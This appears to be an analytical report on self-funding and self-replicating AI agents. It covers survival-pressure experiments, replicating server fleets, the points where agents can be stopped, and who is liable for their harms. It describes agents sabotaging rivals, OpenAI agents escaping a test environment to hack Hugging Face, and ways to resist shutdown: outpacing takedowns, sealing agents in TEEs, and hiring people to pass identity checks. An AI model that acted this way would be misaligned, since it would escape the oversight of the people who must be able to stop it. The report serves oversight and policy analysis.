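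The agents hardly ever chose sabotage. An agent could spend 10 units to make one of the day's jobs worthless to everyone, but only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all, and only when it was maximising its own energy. This is weak evidence against the idea that survival pressure always makes agents turn on one another. Spoiling a rival's job did nothing to increase an agent's own energy, so an agent that cared only about itself had little reason to do it.

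When the goal was the group's total energy, Gemma 4 E4B spent 29% of its turns giving energy away, mostly to revive larger models that soon ran out again. Despite an explicit instruction to stay active, it ran out itself in two of the five runs, which never happened when it was working for itself. In a version where the larger models no longer used extra energy per token, no agent ran out and none donated. Hansen and colleagues did not repeat the sabotage test in that version, so they can't say whether the threat of running out led to the four cases.

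### Agents that didn't know the rule

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* tests the selection argument with 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and were never told they could go bankrupt. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones.

One market paid agents 100 units per answer and charged them 500 for each wrong one, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. A second market also paid 100 units per answer but charged for each text token instead of for wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that worked through the sums cost more to run and went bankrupt sooner than those that guessed. Even at the end, the average agent in the second market was spending 160 units to earn 100.

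A third version removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which could be due to chance. The copying process alone therefore can't explain the fall to 10%. Neither can fear or scheming, because the agents had no information they could have used to scheme.

The agents' work was worse but not dishonest, and the token market never penalised mistakes. The result still matters for services that sell answers for a cent to buyers who seldom check them. A builder who copies whichever agents last longest may end up with agents that no longer do the job properly. The first market shows that copying the longest-lasting agents can also improve the work if customers reliably punish errors.

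### What each experiment varied

| Experiment | What changed between runs | Did the agents know they could be stopped? | Was there a comparison without that threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues | Target, elimination rule, wording | Yes, in the high-pressure runs | Yes |
| Ling and colleagues | Source of pressure, rising or fixed target | There was no such threat | All runs lacked it |
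| Lu and colleagues (accounts) | Whether the company made a profit | Yes | Not in the main experiment |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Poison on the path, mention of a game | Yes | Only a safe path in the treasure test |
| Hansen and colleagues | Individual or group goal, price of text tokens | Yes | Not for sabotage |
| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | What the market charged for | No | Yes, with random removals |

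Only Sakib and colleagues compared an elimination rule with a plain instruction to maximise the score, using the same choices for both. Their result suggests that the survival rule has a separate effect, but three models and 33 events are too few to establish this. The advisor test also casts doubt on whether the models were trying to save themselves.

None of these experiments put an agent's actual running costs at stake. The meme agents could lose only a fictional balance, and a model may behave differently in an apparent game than when it is spending real money. GPT-4o's response to the word "game" shows how large that difference can be, but not in which direction real stakes would shift another model's behaviour. Masumori and colleagues did give the OpenLife agents real budgets and saw no harmful escalation, but they supervised the agents closely and had no comparison group. The experiments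 also used models weaker than the best of late 2026, which might detect a test more easily or work out sooner that harmful actions bring no benefit.

A more decisive experiment would give agents real money and a choice between honest and dishonest work, with the payoffs stated openly. Some agents would have their running costs guaranteed, some would have the same guarantee plus an instruction to maximise profit, and some would be shut down permanently if their balance reached zero. The researchers would also need to vary whether honest work could pay the next bill. If agents cheated more under the survival rule even when honest work was enough, the threat of shutdown would be the likely cause. If they cheated only when honest work fell short, and did so just as often to meet a profit target without the threat, the cause would be a target they couldn't meet honestly.

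## Whether a self-funding agent can be stopped: simulation and infrastructure

A sponsored agent stops when its sponsor stops paying, even if nobody has noticed it causing trouble. An agent that pays its own bills keeps running by default, so stopping it requires somebody to notice it, decide that it should stop and have the means to shut it down.

No agent on record has had both a steady income and working copies of itself. The evidence therefore comes from a simulation, a research review and cases in which companies used their control over money or computing for purposes other than stopping such an agent. It can show what might happen under stated assumptions and what powers companies have, but not how well those powers would work against a real agent.

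### When copies outpace takedowns

An agent that copies itself to other machines no longer depends on a single host. Qu and colleagues give a condition for such a line of copies to persist:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies appear, and λ_takedown is the rate at which others remove them. Suppose that, on average, each copy produces another every 20 days and lasts 30 days before someone takes it down. Each copy then produces an average of 1.5 new ones before it is removed, so the number of copies grows.

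That is only the average outcome. If copying and takedowns happen at random at those rates, a line that starts with one copy has a two in three chance of dying out, because the first few copies may disappear before they reproduce. Once ten copies are running, the chance falls below 2%. A takedown in the first weeks therefore does much more to stop the line than a later one.

The condition also leaves out money, although Qu and colleagues say elsewhere that an agent needs spare funds to copy itself. The line loses a copy when it goes bankrupt, just as it does when a hosting company removes one. Each new copy also adds its own bills. If ten copies of a data service share the customers that one copy had, the line has ten times the costs and about the same income, and soon cannot pay for more copies.

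Takedowns may also be correlated, because copies that share a wallet, a model provider or a source of code updates can all stop at once. A line of agents that has spent years replicating faster than individual copies are taken down could therefore end within hours.

### A fleet that rented its own servers

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, tested copying with EternalSeedBox, a program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. Each copy, or node, is a rented server with its own Bitcoin wallet. It shares videos over the file-sharing system BitTorrent, using only videos whose makers allow anyone to redistribute them. Every twelve hours, the node works through its options in order:

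1. If its server lease has less than two days left, it sends its remaining bitcoin to the richest node it knows of and lets the lease expire.
2. If the lease has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
3. If it can pay for a child and still keep a large enough reserve, it creates one.
4. Otherwise it waits.

A child starts with 30 days' rent and 40% of the bitcoin its parent has left after paying that rent.

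Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real program with a private Bitcoin network and a mock server market in place of its two suppliers. The simulated servers were containers (isolated environments) on one workstation, and a simulated day took about 22 seconds. This is a good way to test whether the program works as designed, but it can't show whether anyone would pay for the service.

In the first run, the founding node had €10,000 and no income. The fleet reached 33 nodes within 25 days. The first node ran out of money on day 49 and the last on day 153. A server cost €98 for 30 days, so €10,000 bought roughly 3,061 days of server time. That could have kept a single node running for more than eight years, but 33 nodes shared it and ran for an average of 93 days each.

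The fleet died out even though it easily met Qu and colleagues' condition for the first 25 days, since new nodes kept appearing and nobody was removing any. Copying protects a line of agents against the loss of any one server, but without income it also uses up their money much faster.

### The income that kept the fleet alive

In the second run, a separate program stood in for customers by paying the nodes bitcoin every day. The founding node started with only about €1,000 in bitcoin and 90 days of prepaid rent. After the first two months, the fleet stayed between about 40 and 80 nodes until day 510, when the workstation crashed. Over the whole run, Dogariu and Pouwelse recorded 268 births and 190 deaths. Most nodes were short-lived, but a few that became rich early kept producing children.

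Dogariu and Pouwelse assumed a generous income for the nodes. They set the payments at up to ten times the fleet's rent, partly because the test network lost about half of the payments. While payments were on, the nodes probably received four or five times what they needed. Total payments also rose with the number of nodes, so new nodes never took customers from old ones, as they probably would in a real market.

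The range of 40 to 80 nodes also reflects the workstation's limits rather than a natural size for such a fleet. The workstation became unreliable with many more than 60 nodes, so the payments stopped when the fleet reached 60 and resumed when it fell to 40. Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge these limits and say the run tests whether the copying works when income is plentiful, not whether the fleet could earn that income.

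Earning the money would be hard, because storage on the fleet cost €241 per terabyte a month, about ten times the commercial price. Dogariu and Pouwelse expect customers to pay extra for material that other services won't carry. But the catalogue they gave the nodes comes from YouTube, where people can generally watch the same videos for free.

### Why the less cautious nodes multiplied

Each node also had a caution trait, c, which determined how much runway it had to keep after paying for a child:

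Reserve = 60 × (1 + c) days

The founding node had a caution of 0.5, so it kept a reserve of at least 90 days. Children inherited their parent's value with a small random change and a slight pull back towards 0.5. The program allowed values from 0.35 to 0.9, which correspond to minimum reserves of 81 to 114 days.

Dogariu and Pouwelse expected less cautious nodes to reproduce faster while they had income, and more cautious ones to survive better when it stopped. Only the first prediction held. After day 200, when caution varied enough among nodes to compare them, the less cautious half reproduced about 50% faster during periods with income. During periods without income, 0.88% of the more cautious nodes died each day, compared with 0.66% of the others.

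This was probably because the pauses were short. A node that spent its savings on a child soon earned them back, while a cautious node delayed having children to prepare for a long shortage that never came. A harsher environment might have reversed the result.

Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, but the less cautious nodes did not take over. On day 450, the least cautious of three groups made up about 40% of the fleet and the most cautious about 43%. The middle group had shrunk from 43% to 16%, which the birth and death rates don't explain. There was only one run, so some of this may be chance.

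If real agents followed the same pattern, a long period of easy income would favour lines of agents that copy themselves early. Those lines would be harder to shut down one server at a time, but they would have smaller reserves to draw on if someone cut off their income.

### Who could still change the code

Dogariu and Pouwelse describe a fleet that needs no human operator after the first node. In the version they tested, however, every node checked a shared code repository once a minute and installed any updates. Whoever controlled the repository could have rewritten or stopped the entire fleet. The nodes also depended on a single server marketplace, and a node that was shutting down sent its money to the operator's wallet if it found no running peer. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to have users vote on code updates and to remove the operator's wallet, so the fleet may become harder to control.

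They also call EternalSeedBox the first self-replicating economic agent to acquire physical infrastructure through a commercial market. This is doubtful, because the market in their runs was simulated and Pouwelse had supervised similar student projects at Delft University of Technology a decade earlier. Bakker, Van de Berg and Boodt built a program to sell file-sharing capacity for bitcoin and spend the money on servers for new copies (*Autonomous Self-replicating Code*, 2016). They reported that the finished version could copy itself and make money. Heijligers, van den Berg and Hoppenbrouwer then built a successor, which they called a "botnet for good" (*PlebNet*, 2017).

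### What "unstoppable" means

The term "unstoppable autonomous agents" comes from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic consortium. The University of Bern (2026), one of the institutions involved, announced the review on 8 June and credited it to more than two dozen researchers. The term refers to agents that nobody can shut down, and the review describes two ways one might arise. Someone, perhaps with malicious intent, could release an agent meant to persist, or an agent built to provide a service could escape its restricted environment and copy itself.

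Allen and colleagues don't claim that such an agent exists. They cite one experiment in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine, and another in which models could do many of the separate tasks needed to spread to outside servers but not the whole sequence. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. These findings may date quickly. The review mentions that the length of tasks that agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR, which measures this, has since put the figure at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

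The review also lists among common misconceptions the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on what one perceives and learns, from execution autonomy, the ability to keep running when others try to interfere. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, but it provides neither kind of autonomy, and an administrator can still turn off the server. On this view, an agent with $1 million and one server is easier to stop than an agent with $1,000 spread over many servers.

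Suzuki's agent, a small neural network on the Solana blockchain, is governed by blockchain rules that nobody can now change, because Suzuki permanently gave up the power to do so in August 2026. The agent still stops if Solana does, and its operator can stop it by turning off the program that proves each step or by withholding a signature that each step requires.

Allen and colleagues consider it an open research question how to detect and shut down an agent on infrastructure that no single party controls. They doubt that a reputation system would be enough, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. They suggest adding spending caps and "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent's permissions when its spending looks abnormal.

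### Where people can still intervene

An agent needs computing, usable money and customers, and companies usually control its access to all three. Its developer may also have kept some control. Two technologies weaken parts of this control: trusted execution environments (TEEs), which keep an agent's key and program sealed, and models that anyone can download and run.

| Who can intervene | What they can do | Does a TEE prevent it? | Does a downloadable model prevent it? |
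|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refuse the agent's calls | No | Yes |
| Host | Turn off the server | No | No |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the agent's tokens | No | No |
| Exchange | Refuse to convert its cryptocurrency | No | No |
| Social platform or marketplace | Suspend its account | No | No |
| Developer | Take back the money, change the program or shut it down | Partly, if the developer has left no way in | No |

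Most of the agents on record used models run by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A provider that blocked an agent could stop every copy of it that used the provider's models, though it might have trouble recognising those copies if their requests came through a reseller such as OpenRouter. The developer of a downloadable model doesn't have this control, because it can't recall copies of the model that people already have. One of the OpenLife agents, nyx, ran on a local copy of Gemma. An agent that runs its model locally needs a computer powerful enough to do so, which makes it more dependent on its host.

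The host's control is the hardest to remove. A TEE doesn't stop the host from switching off the machine, but it may hide what the program is doing, so that the host doesn't know there is a reason to switch it off. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing, which a company could do without reading the program.

They don't think such measures can rule out self-sovereign agents, because copies can run with different companies in different countries. They argue that central control affects "prevalence, not existence". That is probably right, but prevalence matters a great deal when each agent can do only limited harm. Qu and colleagues reply that even a few agents could be important, as early botnets were. But a botnet runs on computers that its makers have broken into, so it needs neither an income nor a company willing to host it. An agent that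 pays for its own computing is easier to stop, because each copy is the customer of a company that could cut it off. If it began stealing its computing, as Adam Back feared in 1998, cutting off its income would no longer be enough to stop it.

A stablecoin's issuer can freeze the tokens in an agent's wallet without the wallet's key, so keeping that key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't prevent a freeze.

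Issuers can freeze their tokens quickly. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), thieves emptied many wallets belonging to the exchange Binance on 29 October. Tether froze about $971 million of its dollar token 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million of USDC three minutes later. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026) reports Binance's own, larger figure for the frozen assets, 2.54 billion US dollars.

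An agent paid through x402 would usually hold USDC, so the issuer, Circle, could freeze its money in the same way. But an issuer would need to know the agent's address and have a reason to act. The Binance theft was enormous and widely watched in the industry, and an agent with $40 would attract much less attention. EternalSeedBox holds bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze.

The GENIUS Act, the US law that regulates stablecoins, requires issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions and to comply with lawful orders, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). A rule proposal under discussion in May would extend the duty to block and freeze beyond an issuer's own customers. This matters for agents because they typically receive USDC from buyers and never deal with the issuer.

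Exchanges have less control over the agent itself. Allen and colleagues point out that financial regulation has mostly applied where people convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money. An agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency never has to convert it, but a developer who wants to spend the agent's profits usually does. Exchanges can therefore reduce the incentive to run a harmful agent even if they can't stop it. They also matter for recovering stolen money. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs says in EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) that recovering more of the money depends on finding it at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it.

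Some agents don't use cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes services that let agents pay through ordinary card networks or bank accounts. Banks and card companies can presumably cut off that access, as they can for any other customer.

**Customers.** A social platform or marketplace can cut off an agent's income, though it can't turn the agent off. GitHub and several publishing sites banned or suspended the OpenLife agent sami, and X could have suspended Spore.fun's accounts. A platform can close an account even if a TEE keeps the password secret, as it did for tee_hee_he. An agent with savings would keep running for a while after losing its customers, so cutting off its income works more slowly than turning off a server.

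Qu and colleagues argue that suspensions also give developers a commercial reason to build agents that don't depend on any one platform, because being suspended is a major risk to an agent's income. Those agents would then be harder to stop when there are other reasons to stop them.

**Developer controls.** A developer can build limits into the wallet before the agent starts. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients and a way to revoke the agent's access in an emergency. The wallet itself should enforce these limits, so that they still hold if the rest of the agent's software misbehaves. If all of an agent's copies share a wallet, the developer can also withdraw the money, which Qu and colleagues note would hinder both the copies' work and their reproduction. Spore.fun's developers kept a kill switch.

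A TEE can remove much of this control, although a developer who also controls the machine can still unplug it. The switch also works only if the developer is paying attention and wants to use it, and a developer who profits from a harmful agent may not want to.

The developer may also be dead. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that keep trading after their owners die or lose their keys. They point out that bankruptcy need not be final, because anyone can send the agent more money, even decades later, but this works only if its program and memory still exist. A blockchain might preserve them, but a hosting company that deletes unpaid servers would not. Even if the program is on a public blockchain, where it is hard to delete, a language model still has to run on someone's computer.

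As a remedy, Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then look for ways to defeat it. In the last one, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks for it and inherits itself when its owner dies. Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to the companies around the agent. Stablecoin issuers would freeze its money and websites would refuse to list it, and neither would need to find its owner.

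## Who answers for what the agent does: law and interviews

Freezing an agent's wallet or turning off its server can prevent further harm, but neither repays people who have already lost money. To get their money back, they need to find a person or company that is legally responsible and able to pay.

Suppose an agent sells cryptocurrency prices over x402 for a cent a call. A misplaced decimal point makes it report a token at a tenth of its real price, and a customer's trading program sells at that price and loses $5,000. The agent's wallet holds $2. An anonymous builder published the agent's code, and somebody else downloaded it and started this copy, which runs in a TEE on a rented server. The agent calls a large AI company's model, and a few hundred people hold the agent's own token.

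No court seems to have decided a case about a self-funding agent's own trading or sales, and no regulator seems to have acted over them, although small disputes could easily go unreported. The best guides are general law and a few lawsuits about other AI agents. Those lawsuits show what plaintiffs will argue, but judges may not accept all of it.

### What the victim could recover

Nobody can sue the agent. As Qu and colleagues point out, legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent actor, and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators liable instead. If the $2 is in USDC, a court could perhaps order Circle to freeze it, but the money would cover only 0.04% of the loss.

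The person who started this copy is a much better target. Under the US E-SIGN Act, a contract made by a program can be valid if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Someone who launched an agent to sell prices, gave it its first money and expected to keep the profit would have trouble denying that the sales were theirs. A contract claim can cover financial losses that the seller could have foreseen, but a careful seller charging one cent per price would limit liability for those losses in the terms of sale. EU rules on digital services let a consumer demand a repair or a refund from a trader. The refund here would be one cent, and the rules leave damages to national law.

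In California, the person who started the copy couldn't blame the agent as a defence. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The victim would still have to prove the rest of the case.

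Lawyers are already relying on this section in a much bigger case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court under California's computer crime law, in a complaint dated 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes its central claim, that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Besides a finding of fault, the group wants an order against further hacking, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Jones (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents and Hugging Face Hack*, reports that the state of California filed its own suit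 over the hack in November.

Neither suit seems to have produced a ruling yet. A win for the plaintiffs would do little to help the trader who lost $5,000, because OpenAI both developed and ran its agents, has plenty of money and is easy to find. The trader knows only a wallet address. The money that funded the agent may have come through an exchange that checked its customer's identity, and a court could order the exchange to disclose the name, but getting the name this way could easily cost more than $5,000.

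If another agent started the copy, the trader would have to trace it back through earlier agents to whoever launched the first one. Qu and colleagues expect this to get harder with each generation, because agents that change their strategies and settings may eventually behave quite differently from the program a person originally wrote.

The anonymous builder is harder to reach and may owe nothing. US courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses by suing a stranger for negligence, with some exceptions, including for certain careless misstatements. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida ruling that let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers, but that case followed a teenager's suicide, not a purely financial loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a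 product. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, and it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business. The builder would face more legal risk if the agent had sold medical advice that injured a customer.

The host has good defences at first. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects it from liability for information that others provide, such as wrong prices posted by a customer. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host that doesn't know it is storing illegal information and acts promptly once it finds out. Until someone complains, a TEE also makes it more believable that the host didn't know.

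The model provider has the most money and probably the weakest connection to the loss. It couldn't use the autonomy defence in California either, since section 1714.46 also covers developers. But the trader would need to show that the provider was at fault and that its fault led to the wrong price. The provider would reply that someone else chose to sell the agent's output without checking it.

Token holders might also be liable. US courts have sometimes treated a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs a project by voting with tokens, as a partnership whose members may owe its debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal judge in California let users who had lost money in a hack proceed with a negligence claim against holders of the project's voting tokens. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another let a token buyer proceed with claims against large investors who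 had allegedly helped run the project. Both rulings came early in the cases and only allowed the claims to go forward. People who hold a memecoin with no vote and no share of the profits look much less like partners.

### The lawsuit over ai16z

The lawsuit that comes closest to being about a self-funding agent also concerns a token, but in this case the token's holders sued. The project, ai16z, presented itself as an investment fund run by an AI agent, and its name played on the nickname of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its creator, Shaw Walters, also founded the company behind ElizaOS, the toolkit on which Spore.fun's agents ran.

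Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* reports that a buyer living in Spain filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York on 20 April 2026. The suit named Walters, his company Eliza Labs, another individual, the project's DAO and 50 unidentified parties. According to Coinlive, the complaint alleged that people had operated the supposedly autonomous agent by hand and that it had earned no revenue. In a project update from ElizaOS (2026), a developer called the suit meritless and said the team had code to prove that it had built everything it promised.

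That dispute ended in a settlement rather than a court ruling. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead'* (2026) reports that the team gave a group of holders its remaining treasury and other available funds. Walters also said that the project's foundation was winding down. Those holders may have recovered far less than they had lost. Buyers of the Spore.fun founder's token also lost nearly everything, but apparently did not sue anyone.

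The complaint against ai16z depended on the agent being less autonomous than its makers had advertised, while the suits against OpenAI concern agents that acted on their own. A builder who advertises an agent as independent can therefore face a fraud claim if people were secretly running it, or a claim for any harm it did if they weren't.

### Why builders want agents that nobody controls

It would be easier to establish who answers for an agent if its builders kept control of it and put their names to it. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) asked people who had deployed agents on blockchains or in TEEs why they preferred not to. They interviewed 13 people, mostly developers and founders, but also a few researchers, a manager and an investor. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. They also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit, with speakers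 including Buterin and Walters.

The developers' main motive was distrust of people. One said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said that buyers trust an agent that holds its own keys because no person can dump its tokens on them. A third argued that nobody should deposit money with an agent unless a trusted execution environment can prove that its developer has no back door. Several also disliked the concentration of power in large companies. The creator of a social app valued an agent that keeps carrying out a group's policy after the people who wrote the policy have left.

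A sealed key stops a builder from emptying the agent's wallet, which is a common way to cheat buyers. It doesn't stop the builder from selling tokens held in another wallet, and it doesn't protect against a model that makes mistakes or acts on a lie.

The interviewees knew about many of these problems, though Hu and colleagues found that they often hadn't foreseen them before launch. The social app's creator said that its agents published material that broke community norms and that nobody could delete. A developer at a cloud company said it was very difficult to build a kill switch into a TEE, or to prove that an agent had stopped for good. Hu and colleagues write that people can't stop an agent that goes wrong without a kill switch, but that adding one means buyers must again trust whoever holds it, which sealing the agent was meant to avoid.

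Some builders added a switch to stop agents. One interviewee had helped add one to Spore.fun that stopped an agent if its token's value had fallen for two weeks. Other interviewees suggested human "counselors" who could veto risky actions. An on-chain game developer said that most current agents would collapse without their data feeds and model access.

The interviewees had less to say about compensation. Two observed that an agent can't suffer punishment, so the threat of it won't deter the agent. A developer whose team ran an agent but hadn't launched its coin still accepted responsibility, saying "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". A court might well agree, but this is one developer's reading of the law. That reading also gives builders who want to avoid liability a reason to give up control.

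The study is better evidence of what such builders say than of how common each view is. The researchers emailed known developers and asked them for introductions, so many participants probably came from the same circles. Nearly all had a stake in the technology, and none spoke for customers or victims. The researchers repeated some of the industry's claims without checking them. For example, they described ai16z as fully managed by an agent, and Truth Terminal as managing its own account, although Ayrey approved its posts.

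### Diffused accountability

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) develop the builders' dilemma into a theory of why such an agent may have nobody to answer for it. They divide the technology under the agent into six layers and argue that those who run each layer have a legitimate reason not to answer for the layers above. They say responsibility "systematically evaporates" with each layer up, and they call the result diffused accountability.

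| Layer | Who runs it | Why they wouldn't answer for the agent, according to Hu and Rong | What they could still do about the wrong price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables | Telecoms companies | They carry traffic whatever it contains | Almost nothing |
| Internet routing | Internet providers | They can't read encrypted messages | Block an address, if a court orders it |
| Blockchain | Operators who check transactions | They must process every valid one | Supply a record of which wallet the customer paid |
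| Shared computing network | Owners of the machines | They can't see inside the TEE | Turn off the machine and disclose who pays for it |
| TEE | Chip maker | It designed the chip so that nobody can look inside | Very little once it has sold the chip |
| Agent | Nobody, in the fully independent case | It isn't a legal person | Give up $2 |

The theory describes the trader's problem quite well, but it doesn't give enough reason to think that people can't answer for what they can't see. An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employer wasn't watching, and the same is true of the keeper of a dangerous animal. Someone who can't read a program running on their machine can still switch it off after a complaint.

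The layers also leave out the people with the strongest connection to the harm, those who chose to start the agent and perhaps chose a TEE so that nobody could interfere. Hu and Rong discuss the original developer, but mostly to argue that a developer without continuing control can't obey an order to stop the agent. That doesn't excuse the developer from paying for the damage. Hu and Rong also acknowledge moral entanglement, a philosophical idea under which people can be responsible for an agent's later actions without controlling it from day to day, but they leave it for future research.

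Their main example is doubtful too. They say that not even Spore.fun's developers can terminate its agents, but the interview study they co-wrote reports the kill switch.

Hu and Rong also repeat four reasons why law fails against such agents, from earlier work with Janna Tay. No single country's law fully covers an agent on a global network, the agent's design resists outside control, punishing the person who launched it may not stop it, and the agent itself can't bear legal duties. The second and third reasons matter for stopping the agent, but the trader wants $5,000 and would be no worse off if the agent kept running.

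In *Agents, Inc*, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach argues that existing tort, contract and agency law can't close the gap alone. The law must provide ways to identify who is responsible, trace the cause of the harm, establish who gave the agent its authority and, where money is at risk, make sure that funds are available. The trader can probably trace the cause, since the wrong price and the payment are both on record, but it is harder to identify who is responsible and find funds to cover the loss.

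### When the owner dies or walks away

An agent with a known owner can also lose that owner. Suppose the person who started the price-selling agent dies in March, and the decimal point error happens in June. The agent's wallet and program presumably belong to the estate, but the heirs may not know about them, and heirs can usually refuse an inheritance.

Hu and Fangting call an agent in this position "feralized", by analogy with domestic animals that go wild. The same can happen if its owner is a DAO whose members stop voting. The blockchain doesn't register the owner's absence, so the agent keeps running. With nobody monitoring or correcting it, Hu and Fangting expect its behaviour to drift towards whatever keeps it paid. The harm might come from the agent working well rather than malfunctioning, as when feral cats kill birds.

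Owners are usually liable for what their domestic animals do, but if a feral animal does damage, the victim generally bears the loss. Many countries therefore punish people who abandon animals. A similar rule for agents would penalise owners who walk away without shutting them down, though it would do little to prevent agents being left running when an owner dies unexpectedly.

Under Hu and Fangting's fictional 2035 standard, an agent's named heir can claim it once a registry confirms the owner's death. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool. These rules would create new dangers. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agents. Someone holding a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep collecting the profits. Worst of all, an automatic transfer on death would give the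 heir of a valuable agent a reason to have its owner killed.

The standard, the death registry and the attacks are all speculative. Hu and Fangting developed them partly by playing defender and attacker in dialogue with language models. Some of the groundwork is real, including ERC-8004 and ERC-7878, a 2025 proposal that would let a token's owner record a will on the blockchain. But there is no record of an agent that kept paying its own bills after its owner died. Most agents earn so little that one whose owner died would probably run out of money before anyone had to decide who inherits it, though one with a large donated balance could last for years.

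An orphaned agent may behave well. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out that being self-sovereign and being rogue are related but different. OpenAI's agents went rogue while they still had an owner whom people could sue. An orphan might sell accurate price data for a decade, and the lack of an owner to sue would become a problem only when it made a mistake.

### Testing the remedies on a $2 wallet

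A rule that each agent must have a named responsible person would help the trader most, because the trader would know whom to sue. Parts of such a rule already exist. Larger online marketplaces must collect a seller's name and contact details before letting it sell to EU consumers, but an agent selling from its own server avoids that check. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January, holds organisations accountable for their agents whether or not they follow its voluntary advice. None of this helps if the named person has no money, or is a stranger whose name the builder paid $50 to use.

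Identity records for agents are more useful when they lead to a person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil and Al Kafi, 2026) proposes a record with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a history of its behaviour, a cryptographic identity, and a delegation that ties its actions to an accountable human. Suzuki goes further technically, deriving a small network's internal settings from its secret key so that the blockchain rejects a substitute. This would show which agent sold the wrong price, but the trader already knows which wallet took the payment. Only the delegation adds information, and an anonymous builder has no reason to fill it in honestly.

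A bond or insurance would provide the missing money. If the agent had been required to deposit $5,000 with a third party before trading, the trader could claim that money without having to find anyone. But $5,000 would run a $3-a-day agent for about four and a half years, so few small agents could afford the deposit. Insurance could be much cheaper. With a 1% chance each year of one $5,000 loss, the expected cost is $50 a year, or about 14 cents a day, before the insurer's expenses and profit.

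That estimate assumes one victim at a time. A price feed sends the same mistake to all its customers, and if 20 of them lost $5,000 each, the bill would be $100,000. An insurer would want to know who built the agent and how well it worked before covering it, so compulsory insurance might push anonymous builders to identify themselves. Payment facilitators could enforce the requirement by refusing to process payments to uninsured sellers, though a seller could then look for a less strict facilitator.

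Spending limits wouldn't have helped, because they cap what an agent can pay out, and this agent did its damage through what it sold. They help other victims, such as a sponsor whose agent is tricked into sending money to a scammer.

Legal duties on hosts would mainly help protect the agent's next customer. A host that had to act on complaints could turn off the faulty price feed within hours, and one that had to check its customers' identities could tell a court who rented the server. Making hosts liable for the damage would give the trader a defendant able to pay. But it would also make hosts wary of renting to anyone whose program they couldn't inspect, including people who use TEEs for ordinary privacy. Agents could also move to hosts in countries without such duties.

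Qu and colleagues consider making the agent itself a legal person for limited purposes, much as a company is. A court could then fine it, order it to stop, and require it to carry insurance or post a bond, without anyone having to believe it deserves human rights. They see a practical case for this, because an injunction or a claim for compensation has to be directed at something that can hold assets.

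Qu and colleagues object that people would use the agent to escape liability. A builder could put a risky business into an agent, take out the profits and leave victims to sue an empty wallet. They therefore prefer to let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while keeping those who enable or profit from it liable, especially if they omitted required safeguards. They also doubt that liability will deter everyone, since launching an agent is cheap and some people will do it anonymously or out of malice. But the agents they cite as evidence, Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, had publicly known builders who could be held liable.

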